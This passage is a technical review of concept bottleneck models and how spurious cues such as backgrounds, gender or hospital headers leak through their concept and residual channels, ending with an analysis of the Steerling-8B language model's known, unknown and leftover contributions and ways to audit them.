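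Making the list takes the most judgment of any step. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes asking both people and the language model GPT-3.5-turbo to flag misleading concepts in models that classify birds or pets. Its instructions define a concept as spurious if it is not a physical attribute of the object and may correlate with the label only because of dataset bias. That definition suits birds but not every task. A stove is not part of a person, for example, but it is fair evidence that the person is frying something. The definition also works only for named concepts. For an unnamed feature, an auditor can look at the images with the highest and lowest values and guess what each group has in common, or start from records such as which hospital took each X-ray.

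Researchers usually build test sets for birds by pasting the birds onto different backgrounds. The best-known example is Waterbirds, which the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses as its running example. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds when most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. In Waterbirds-100, the stricter version in *Discover-then-Name* (2024), every training image follows this pattern, and waterbirds over land and landbirds over water appear only in the test set.

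The mismatched groups are often small, so a model's measured accuracy on them is uncertain. If a model correctly classifies 70% of a group of 50 photographs, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points.

For step 5, the auditor should train the classifier on images from step 2, because on the original images a residual that encoded only the species would also predict the usual background. Reading the cue from the residual does not prove that the label predictor uses it, as Skirzyński and colleagues found with unfamiliar robot feet. A stronger check is to paste the same bird onto a new background, recompute the concepts and residual features, and give the label predictor the old concepts with the new residual. If the label changes, the background is affecting it through the residual. Combining the new concepts with the old residual tests whether the background also affects the label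 through the concepts. Pasting can leave visible edges, so the auditor also needs a control that pastes the bird onto a different background of the same kind as the original.

None of the experiments below carries out all five steps, and few isolate the residual. Yuksekgonul and colleagues came closer to isolating it because they compared two models with the same concept part, one with a residual and one without. Deleting "dog" from the concepts helped slightly less in the model with the residual.

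### Birds on aircraft carriers and in saunas

Koh and colleagues made TravelingBirds, now a standard dataset, by pasting photographed birds onto new backgrounds. Yellow-headed blackbirds, for example, appear on aircraft carriers in the training set and in saunas in the test set. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained several kinds of concept model on this dataset, first with a complete concept set and then with an incomplete one.

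With the incomplete set, their model MixCEM was the most accurate on the new backgrounds, with or without corrections. Its lead over IntCEM once all the concepts were corrected is the most informative result, because the two models were about equally accurate on the familiar pairings. After those corrections, both label predictors had the true value of each concept, and the only input that still depended on the photograph was the extra information in the concept vectors. The background must therefore have affected IntCEM's predicted labels through that information. It is not quite a separate unlabelled channel, since the vectors belong to named concepts, but a user has no more control over it than over such a channel.

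The results with the complete set are harder to explain. Before any corrections, plain bottleneck models, probabilistic ones that build on fixed concept vectors, and hybrids with unlabelled neurons all beat MixCEM on the new backgrounds. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that representing a concept the same way in every image blocks information unrelated to the concepts, so the model has to learn features that also work for birds on unusual backgrounds. This explanation fits the plain and probabilistic models but not the hybrid, which could have stored background information in its 50 unlabelled neurons.

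An open channel is apparently not enough to make a model depend on the background. The hybrid may have gained little from the background because its concept set was complete, but the experiment doesn't test this. Running the hybrid in bottleneck mode on the same photographs would have shown how much it used the channel.

### Leakage poisoning

A model can also fail on unusual images without having learned a shortcut. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added noise to the test images by changing up to 10% of the colour values to their maximum or minimum. On CUB with all 112 concepts, a plain bottleneck model's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 14.4%. After they corrected every concept, accuracy was 98.0% on both clean and noisy images, because the label predictor then received the same 0s and 1s with or without noise.

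Concept embedding models did not recover in this way. Even with every concept corrected, they were less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, because the network computes the concept vectors from the noisy image. In a two-dimensional plot of these vectors, clean and noisy images formed separate clusters both before and after the corrections. Hybrid models showed the same separation. MixCEM was designed to prevent this leakage poisoning.

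The paper proposes a minimum standard called bounded intervenability. After someone corrects a set of concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that knows only those concepts, however unusual the images are. The researchers estimated that classifier's accuracy with a small network trained on true concepts, some of them masked at random. Among the models that can make up for missing concepts, only MixCEM usually met the standard on noisy images, and it fell short on CIFAR-10 and in a small part of the CelebA test. On AwA2-Incomplete, MixCEM was up to 48 points more accurate than a concept embedding model.

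The researchers found the same advantage on images that were blurred, rotated or reduced in size. In a more demanding test, models saw 11 handwritten digits, only five of them labelled, and had to decide whether the total exceeded a quarter of its maximum. The researchers then replaced the handwriting with photographs of house numbers. With all five labelled digits corrected, MixCEM ranked a random "yes" example above a random "no" example about 31 percentage points more often than the concept embedding model did.

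Removing parts of MixCEM one at a time suggests which ones matter. Randomly dropping residual vectors during training made little difference on CUB-Incomplete but helped on CelebA. Corrections became less effective on both clean and noisy images when the model was trained with less weight on the loss for predicting labels from its fixed vectors and the true concepts. Adjusting the concept probabilities after training to reduce overconfidence helped on noisy images when concepts were missing. This makes sense because MixCEM reduces the residual only when a concept prediction is uncertain.

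Noise of this kind is not a spurious cue, because it does not correlate with any species. It corrupts the residual's representation of the image, whereas a shortcut can work even when that representation is accurate. In TravelingBirds, the model has seen the sauna background with other species and may predict one of them because of it. An auditor who has tested a model on noisy images therefore still has to test it on mismatched backgrounds.

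### Backgrounds that have names

Most of the Waterbirds experiments on concept models trace the cue through a named concept. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, started with an ordinary network that recognised 96% of waterbirds on water but only 67% on land. They extracted logic rules from it in rounds. In each round, a selector that uses only the concepts sends some images to a new set of rules and leaves the rest for the next round. After the last round, a neural network they call the residual handles the remaining images.

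Here, "residual" means a part of the model that takes over whole images, instead of one that adds unlabelled features to the concepts of every image. The shortcut appeared in the rules, where the named concept "forest" helped explain why the network had mistaken a waterbird for a landbird. It was visible only because the researchers had included backgrounds among the concepts.

To remove it, they fine-tuned the original network with extra layers that use regression to subtract the effect of the background from its internal features. When they extracted the rules again, the new rules were right for 89% to 91% of waterbirds on either background and no longer mentioned backgrounds. The absence of backgrounds from the rules is weak evidence that the fine-tuning worked, because the method admits a concept only if the network's features predict it with at least 70% accuracy. After fine-tuning,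 every background concept fell below that threshold, so the rules could not have mentioned one. The similar accuracy on land and water is much better evidence.

A table in a companion paper, *Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023), gives worst-group accuracy with and without the residual network.

| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|
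| Ordinary network | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Network after fine-tuning | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| Rules alone, for the images they cover | 91.0% | 93.7% |
| Rules and residual network, all images | 90.2% | 92.1% |

The top row shows why average accuracy is not enough. The bottom two rows contain an error, because a model's average accuracy over all groups cannot be lower than its accuracy on the worst group. Even if the 1.6-point drop from adding the residual is real, it does not show that background information remained in the residual. The residual network receives the images that were hardest for the rules to classify, and it would probably do worse on them even if it ignored the background.

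*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports a simpler test on Waterbirds. Retraining a linear concept model with only the bird-related concepts raised accuracy by about 13 points on each of the two worst groups and by 3.8 points overall. Retraining it with only the background concepts lowered accuracy on those two groups by 11.1 and 7.5 points and left the groups that match the training pattern largely unaffected. In this case, the background cue clearly went through named concepts, and deleting them removed much of it.

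### Gender in photographs of everyday actions

Deleting concepts works less well when the cue is spread over hundreds of them. In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) studied a naturally occurring cue, the gender of the people photographed. They used 20,792 photographs from ImSitu, a dataset of people doing things such as frying or pedalling, and kept the 200 most common actions. Men and women appear about equally often overall, but within a typical action one gender makes up about 62% of the photographs. A language model wrote nearly 2,000 concepts, mostly objects and places, and CLIP scored how well each one matched each photograph.

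Their measure, bias amplification, comes from *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018). One classifier predicts a person's gender from the model's predicted action. Another predicts it from the true action, after researchers add random errors to the true labels to make them only as accurate as the model. Bias amplification is the first classifier's accuracy minus the second's. A positive value means that the model's predictions reveal more about gender than the true labels do at the same accuracy. The paper found that models' predictions still revealed gender when the true labels in their dataset gave almost no clue to it, so balancing the data did not solve the problem.

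| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no further training | 30.7% | 7.1 points |
| Ordinary classifier on CLIP's image vectors | 44.1% | 8.7 points |
| Concept model with sparse weights | 41.5% | 8.2 points |
| Concept model using only the top k concept scores | 43.4% | 7.8 points |
| The same, with adversarial training | 42.7% | 6.3 points |

Making predictions through concepts barely reduced gender bias, although few of the concepts related to gender. Tong and colleagues attribute this to leakage, and one photograph of a person frying food shows how it could happen. For this photograph, 332 concepts contributed to the correct answer. The largest contributions came from sensible concepts such as "a stove", but the 307 smallest contributions added up to about as much as the eight largest. When the researchers kept only the top 25 concepts, the model answered "cooking"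 instead.

They tried removing the concepts most associated with gender, which included obvious ones such as "a necktie" and "a blouse", but also "clay" and "a mat". When they retrained the model without these concepts, the bias did not fall, and they suspect that the model had recovered the gender information from the remaining scores. Setting the same concepts to zero without retraining reduced the bias by half a point or less and lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points. Keeping only the strongest scores for each photograph reduced the bias by a similar amount, about 0.35 points, but raised accuracy. The largest reduction came from adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict gender from the model's output and the model is trained to prevent it from succeeding.

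These models have no residual channel, so the leaked information passes through the named concepts' scores. The results suggest that adding a residual channel would have made little difference to this bias. It would at most give the label predictor everything in CLIP's image vectors, which the ordinary classifier already had, and that classifier's bias was only half a point higher. CLIP on its own scored 7.1, so much of the bias may have been there before the concept models were trained. The study doesn't include the second step of the shortcut test, because it has no test set in which gender is unrelated to the action. It shows that predictions rely on gender, but not how much accuracy would fall if the association disappeared.

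### Cues hidden in named concepts

These results are a reason to check the concept scores before blaming the residual. One way to do so is the swap test that Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez used on CUB. If the scores for "red" represent the same thing in two models, the label predictor of one should work with the concept predictor of the other. The researchers also ran the test on drawings of simple shapes, with ten concepts for shape, colour, size and position, and five classes. They varied λ, the weight on learning the concepts, and trained five models at each setting.

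| λ | Own label predictor | Another model's label predictor | Concepts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

With little concept training, every model still solved the task, but its neurons encoded information in a way that no other model could use. Training one concept predictor with five label predictors at once, each missing a random fifth of the concepts, raised the swapped accuracy on the classes at λ = 0.1 from 26.1% to 48.6%, compared with 20% for guessing. Only 62.3% of the concepts were correct, compared with 50% for guessing, so much of the model-specific encoding remained.

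A failed swap is not evidence of a shortcut. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez suggest that each model had rearranged the concepts in its own way, so the neurons could have held accurate information about shape and colour under the wrong names. A swap can also succeed when all the models share a shortcut. The method cannot test residual features, because they have no names by which to match them across models. The third feature of one model need not correspond to the third feature of another, so a swap would fail whatever they contained. An auditor can still swap only the named scores and leave each model its own residual, but if accuracy holds up, the label predictor may be ignoring the concepts.

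Disagreement between the models is a warning sign that is easy to check. On one photograph of a groove-billed ani, five concept predictors gave probabilities for "grey legs" that ranged from 0.02 to 0.99, and the label predictor mistook the bird for a shiny cowbird, a similar dark bird. This check would miss a cue that all five had learned, because the cue would not produce any disagreement.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test that works on a single model. It gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone is male and stores the name of a basketball team in the score for "young". The test ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, starts with the weakest, and trains one linear classifier on the true values of those concepts and another on the model's scores for them. If the classifier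 trained on the scores predicts the label much better, the scores contain information other than the concepts.

This test detects extra information of any kind. To check whether that information is the team name, an auditor could train the two classifiers as before and compare them on photographs in which men and women wear the same shirts. If the extra accuracy disappears on these photographs, it came from the shirts.

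### Whether shortcuts count against leakage

Researchers disagree about whether shortcuts are a reason to avoid leakage. Parisini and colleagues regard leakage as a safety problem, and give an example from cancer diagnosis. A tumour's grade describes how aggressive it looks under a microscope, and its stage describes how far it has spread. Doctors define the two separately and need to assess each one, but they are correlated, so a model's score for grade may also contain information about stage. If the correlation is different at another hospital, the mixed score will mislead the label predictor. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* goes further and classes all leakage as shortcut learning.

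Espinosa Zarlenga counts Marconato and colleagues (2022) among the others who make the safety argument. Espinosa Zarlenga calls the concern about shortcuts legitimate and does not try to rebut it, because shortcuts are a general limitation of deep neural networks. In this view, blaming them on leakage could hide their real source and cut researchers off from the large body of existing work on robustness.

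A lot of the evidence supports Espinosa Zarlenga on where shortcuts come from. The ordinary network on Waterbirds had no concepts and no residual channel, yet it misclassified more than a third of the examples in the group it did worst on. In the concept models, the cue often went through a named concept. Ghosh and colleagues' successful repair changed the underlying network and didn't require a theory of leakage. Closing the residual channel alone would have left all of these shortcuts in place.

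But this does not explain why the same cue does more damage in one design than another. The bottleneck model that Koh and colleagues tested did better on new backgrounds than the ordinary network, although they cautioned that this depends on which concepts are chosen and what changes in the test. A residual channel can remove any protection the bottleneck gives. The comparison of IntCEM with MixCEM shows that the way a model handles leaked information can change its accuracy on new backgrounds by more than ten points.

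The safety argument also better explains why the cue is hard to remove. A person who finds "forest" among the named concepts can delete it, and this kind of deletion helped a great deal on Waterbirds. But if the model has a residual, the forest cue may remain even after every concept is corrected. An ordinary network has the same weakness, but it has no list of concepts that users could mistake for a full explanation of its answer.

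Being general is therefore not a good reason to leave a problem out when judging leakage. It is also a mistake to treat every leak as a shortcut. Parisini and colleagues' proposed leakage scores count extra information whether or not it is spurious, so a high score doesn't show whether a particular model is dangerous. The hybrid did well on TravelingBirds with a complete concept set, which is a reason to test each model instead of judging it by its design.

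## Known and unknown concepts in a language model

Steerling-8B, a language model built by the AI company Guide Labs, applies the same idea to text. It has about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 unknown ones, far more concepts than any of the image models. Guide Labs announced its release in *Steerling-8B* (February 2026), and the full paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, followed in August.

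The label the language model predicts is a token, meaning a word or part of one. The model is trained to fill in tokens that have been hidden in a text. It writes new text the same way, in blocks of 64 hidden tokens. No list of concepts could determine every word, comma and line of code, so the concept set is bound to be incomplete.

### Splitting the hidden state

For each position in a text, the network computes a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model multiplies h by a list of weights W_y for each token y in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and a higher score makes the token more likely. Steerling-8B first writes the hidden state as a sum of three vectors:

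h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.

The term k̂ is the sum of the known concepts' learned vectors, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1 that depends on the text. The term û is the same kind of sum for the unknown concepts, and ε = h − k̂ − û is what remains. Neither û nor ε has human labels, so together they make up the residual channel.

The output step is linear, so each score splits in the same way:

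score of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y.

Suppose the token "lawyer" scores 10, with 3 from the known concept "law", 2 from other known concepts, 4 from unknown concepts and 1 from the leftover. Removing "law" and keeping everything else lowers the score to 7.

However, ε is defined so that the three parts always add up to h. Unless something removes or changes a part, the output step receives the same vector as it would in an ordinary language model, so the concepts divide up the information that reaches the output without restricting it. A correction also works only if ε keeps its old value. If the software recomputed ε after removing "law", ε would grow by exactly the amount removed, and "lawyer" would score 10 again.

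### Where the two kinds of concept come from

The split between known and unknown concepts comes from concept bottleneck generative models, which Aya Ismail, a co-founder of Guide Labs, and colleagues introduced in 2024. A generative model has to produce a whole image or text, and a short list of concepts doesn't specify most of it. For example, many different faces are smiling and grey-haired. These models therefore pass both named concepts and an unknown part to the generator, and a training penalty discourages the unknown part from repeating the concepts.

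*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) used the same penalty, which reduces the cosine similarity between the known and unknown vectors. This pushes the vectors towards a right angle, but perpendicular vectors can still carry the same information. If the known part stores a value c as (c, 0) and the unknown part stores it as (0, c), the cosine similarity is always zero even though both contain c. Steerling-8B instead penalises covariance across many tokens, which would detect this duplication.

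The model's named concepts come from Atlas, an automatic labelling system. A language model wrote about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages of text. Guide Labs grouped similar tags, discarded groups that made no sense and merged duplicates. Nearly all the concepts in the resulting library are topics, but it also has about 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 related to alignment. A second model then used the library to label the whole training text.

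The Atlas concept names seem good. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people rated how well names fitted a list of typical words, and gave the Atlas names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. The labels on individual passages, which this model's training treats as true, are another model's predictions and are less reliable. When a language model judged whether the predicted concepts were really present, they averaged 2.94 out of 5.

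The unknown concepts are meant to capture recurring patterns that the library misses. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples such as British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. The number of unknown concepts was a design choice, and in tests on a smaller model, five for every known concept worked no better than three.

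The unknown concepts can also express less than you would expect from their number. To save memory, Guide Labs builds all 101,196 unknown-concept vectors from the same 256 directions, so û can vary in only 256 of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions. Adding more unknown concepts does not add directions, which may be why the larger set did not help.

### The safeguards in training

Suppose most notes from one hospital in the training text describe patients who died, and every note from that hospital opens with its header. The header then helps predict the word "died", but the library has no concept for the header. Training includes four safeguards against different leaks, but none is designed for a cue like this.

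The reconstruction loss targets predictions that go through the leftover. It trains the unknown concepts to match everything in the hidden state that the labelled concepts do not explain:

L_rec = average of ‖û − (h − k̂_true)‖²,

where k̂_true is the sum of the vectors for the labelled concepts. The better û matches this target, the less remains for ε. But this moves information into the unknown concepts, not the named ones. The unknown concepts learn to represent the header, if the hidden state does. They also learn to represent any named concept that the labelling model missed, because a missing label leaves that concept in the target.

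The independence loss, a covariance penalty like those in the image models, is meant to reduce re-encoding and adjusts only the unknown side. For T hidden tokens, the penalty equals T − 1 times the average squared covariance between a number in k̂ and a number in û. The paper calls the penalty normalised, but the penalty does not correct for the size of the vectors, so halving û cuts it to a quarter. The reconstruction loss discourages this shrinking.

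*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defends measuring only linear dependence on the grounds that the output step is also linear. Zero covariance ensures that the known and unknown contributions to any score are uncorrelated. But as in the image models, a covariance penalty can miss dependence on a combination of concepts. If law and medicine were independent topics that each appeared in half of the texts, the penalty would not detect an unknown concept that was active in exactly those texts that covered one topic but not the other. The score still splits exactly into known and unknown contributions when they are dependent, because it is their sum.

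*When Covariance Is Not Enough* (2026) replaces the linear penalty in a related model of single cells with a kernel-based one, which can detect nonlinear dependence. In that model, the unknown part is supposed to contain the cell donor's identity. Even a perfect independence penalty can leave such information in the unknown part, along with the forest in the bird example and the hospital header.

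Randomly dropping the leftover, ε, also discourages the model from relying on it. Guide Labs set the dropout rate at 10% for the main training run and later raised it to 30%. Kalampalikis and colleagues randomly dropped their whole residual channel, but Guide Labs drops only the leftover and keeps the unknown concepts on, so dropout doesn't push the model to use named concepts instead of unnamed ones.

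Guide Labs feeds the model the labelled concepts during part of training, to limit the concept leakage that joint training encourages. At first, the model always receives them. The rate then falls to half, and reaches zero in a later training stage, to prepare the model for text without labels.

A test on a smaller model shows why the timing matters. Guide Labs asked a language model to score, from 1 to 5, how well the tokens that each concept promotes match the concept's name. The score reached about 3.7 when the rate stayed at half, but stalled near 2.6 when the rate fell to zero early. Prediction accuracy was unaffected. In the full model, the score stayed at about 3.8 after the rate reached zero, so the early training seems to have had a lasting effect.

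The independence loss compared the known concepts with the unknown ones, but nothing kept the leftover from repeating them. This became apparent only after the main run, so Guide Labs added a second term for the leftover in the next stage, mid-training.

### How much goes through concepts

The paper measures the share of each score that comes from concepts as

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|).

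The table gives this share after each stage of training, with the independence loss on new text. Post-training taught the model to follow instructions.

| Stage | Known and unknown concepts | Leftover | Independence loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 85.1% | 14.9% | 1.907 |
| Mid-training | 87.6% | 12.4% | 1.546 |
| Post-training | 89.3% | 10.7% | 2.863 |

The paper reports no separate figures for known and unknown concepts, which is a serious omission because known concepts could supply most of the 87.6% or almost none of it. It also doesn't report how well the model predicts tokens from its known concepts alone, which a test in bottleneck mode would measure.

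A small leftover can also decide the answer. Suppose the concepts together give 9 points to "river" and 9 to "forest", and the leftover gives 1 point to "river". Concepts then account for 90% of the score for "river", but "river" scores higher than "forest" only because of the leftover.

Post-training left known and unknown concepts less well separated than they were after the main run. The paper reports in its text that the independence loss decreased, but its figures show an 85% increase. The share credited to concepts also rose, so a higher share does not mean a cleaner separation. The researchers suggest that concepts may be harder to predict in conversations, where the user's text and the assistant's can differ a lot.

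The separation had already worsened in the last third of the main run, when the model was relying more on its own concept predictions and training was hiding more of each text. The researchers attribute the decline to this combination. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test the two causes separately.

### Whether the separation improves with scale

Guide Labs trained smaller models with the same concept library to see how these measures change with size. Both the share credited to concepts and the separation improved with more computing power, in next-word models and in models that fill in hidden tokens. Increasing model size mainly improved separation, while adding training text mainly helped concepts promote tokens that matched their names.

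The evidence for very large models is weaker. The small models' computing budgets varied by a factor of about 30, and Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times the largest of those budgets. The researchers fitted one set of curves using computing power alone and another using model size and amount of text as separate variables. The table compares both sets of predictions with Steerling-8B's results after mid-training.

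| Measure | Predicted from computing power | Predicted from size and text | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share from concepts | 91.5% | 84.4% | 87.6% |
| Independence loss | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |

The paper emphasises that the model separated its concepts better than the first curve predicted. But the second curve fitted the small models more closely, and the loss was two and a half times what that curve predicted. The leftover's share can fall to zero under the first curve but levels off at about 14% under the second.

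The raw loss is also hard to compare between models, because it depends on the size of the vectors as well as how they are related. A version based on correlations would avoid this. In an earlier account, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) also trained classifiers to detect named concepts from different parts of the model. Detection worked better from the concept part than from the residual part at every model size, which shows that the concept part holds more of this information, but the residual part could still hold a lot of it.

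Making the model interpretable lowers its performance somewhat, though the loss apparently does not grow. After mid-training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size. All six used at least twice as much computing power.

### Removing the leftover

Deleting the leftover term ε, so that h̄ = k̂ + û, forces every prediction through concepts. Guide Labs tried this on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The share credited to concepts became 100% by definition, but the model predicted text worse from the start and never caught up. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending from four options, accuracy levelled off at around 0.31, compared with 0.36 when ε was kept. Random guessing gives 0.25, so removing ε nearly halved the model's advantage over guessing.

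That is a large effect for what Guide Labs calls a "small correction term" in the model's software package. It also fits poorly with the 2025 account, where the equation has no leftover and Ismail and colleagues report that models with and without concepts performed almost equally well.

The restriction to 256 directions may explain part of the loss. Without ε, any information outside those directions has to pass through the known concepts. In a separate test that kept ε, lifting the restriction raised the concepts' share from about 80% to 90%. The paper does not test a model with neither ε nor the restriction, so removing ε could cause a smaller loss in a different design. Even then, predictions could go mainly through unknown concepts.

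### What exact attribution leaves open

The exact split helps researchers decide which concepts to examine. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) used it to study why Steerling-8B became more overconfident when the prompt contained examples that encouraged action. In the health example, concepts for procedures and general reasoning changed more than medical concepts did.

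For an unknown concept, though, the split doesn't show what the concept represents, only that, for example, concept 51,207 added 2 points to "died". Guide Labs names unknown concepts after training by listing the tokens that each one promotes most. Unknown concepts are less coherent than known ones by a measure computed from the model itself, typically scoring 0.20 to 0.30 compared with 0.35 to 0.45, but a language model rated the two groups as similarly clear.

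This kind of name describes what a concept does to the output, not what activates it. If an unknown concept responded to the hospital's header and promoted "died", "fatal" and "deceased", it would probably be named "death". A user would then see that "death" contributed to the word "died", which sounds reasonable and hides the shortcut. The 2025 account gives a way to estimate which input tokens activate a concept. This could reveal the header, but it is only an estimate, and someone would have to apply it to the right concept.

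Known concepts can also be misleading. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a "sports" concept that also contains hidden information about gender. The concept's contribution to the score would still be exact, but its name would describe only part of what it contained.

Exact attribution does not guarantee effective interventions either. After the main training run, Guide Labs tried to steer the model's text by adding a concept's vector to the hidden states. For roughly a third of the concepts, mainly less common ones, the concept's activation stayed near zero however much of the vector they added. Training the model on such interventions improved the results. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), which also tested interventions on Steerling-8B's known concepts, concludes that methods of this kind could not correct language models' errors.

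The paper doesn't test for spurious cues in the unknown concepts or the leftover. Such a test would be easier to run here than in most image models because the score splits exactly into known, unknown and leftover parts. An auditor could take notes from several hospitals, swap only their headers, and see how much each part of the score for "died" changes. To measure how many errors the shortcut causes, the auditor would need notes in which the header is unrelated to whether the patient died.
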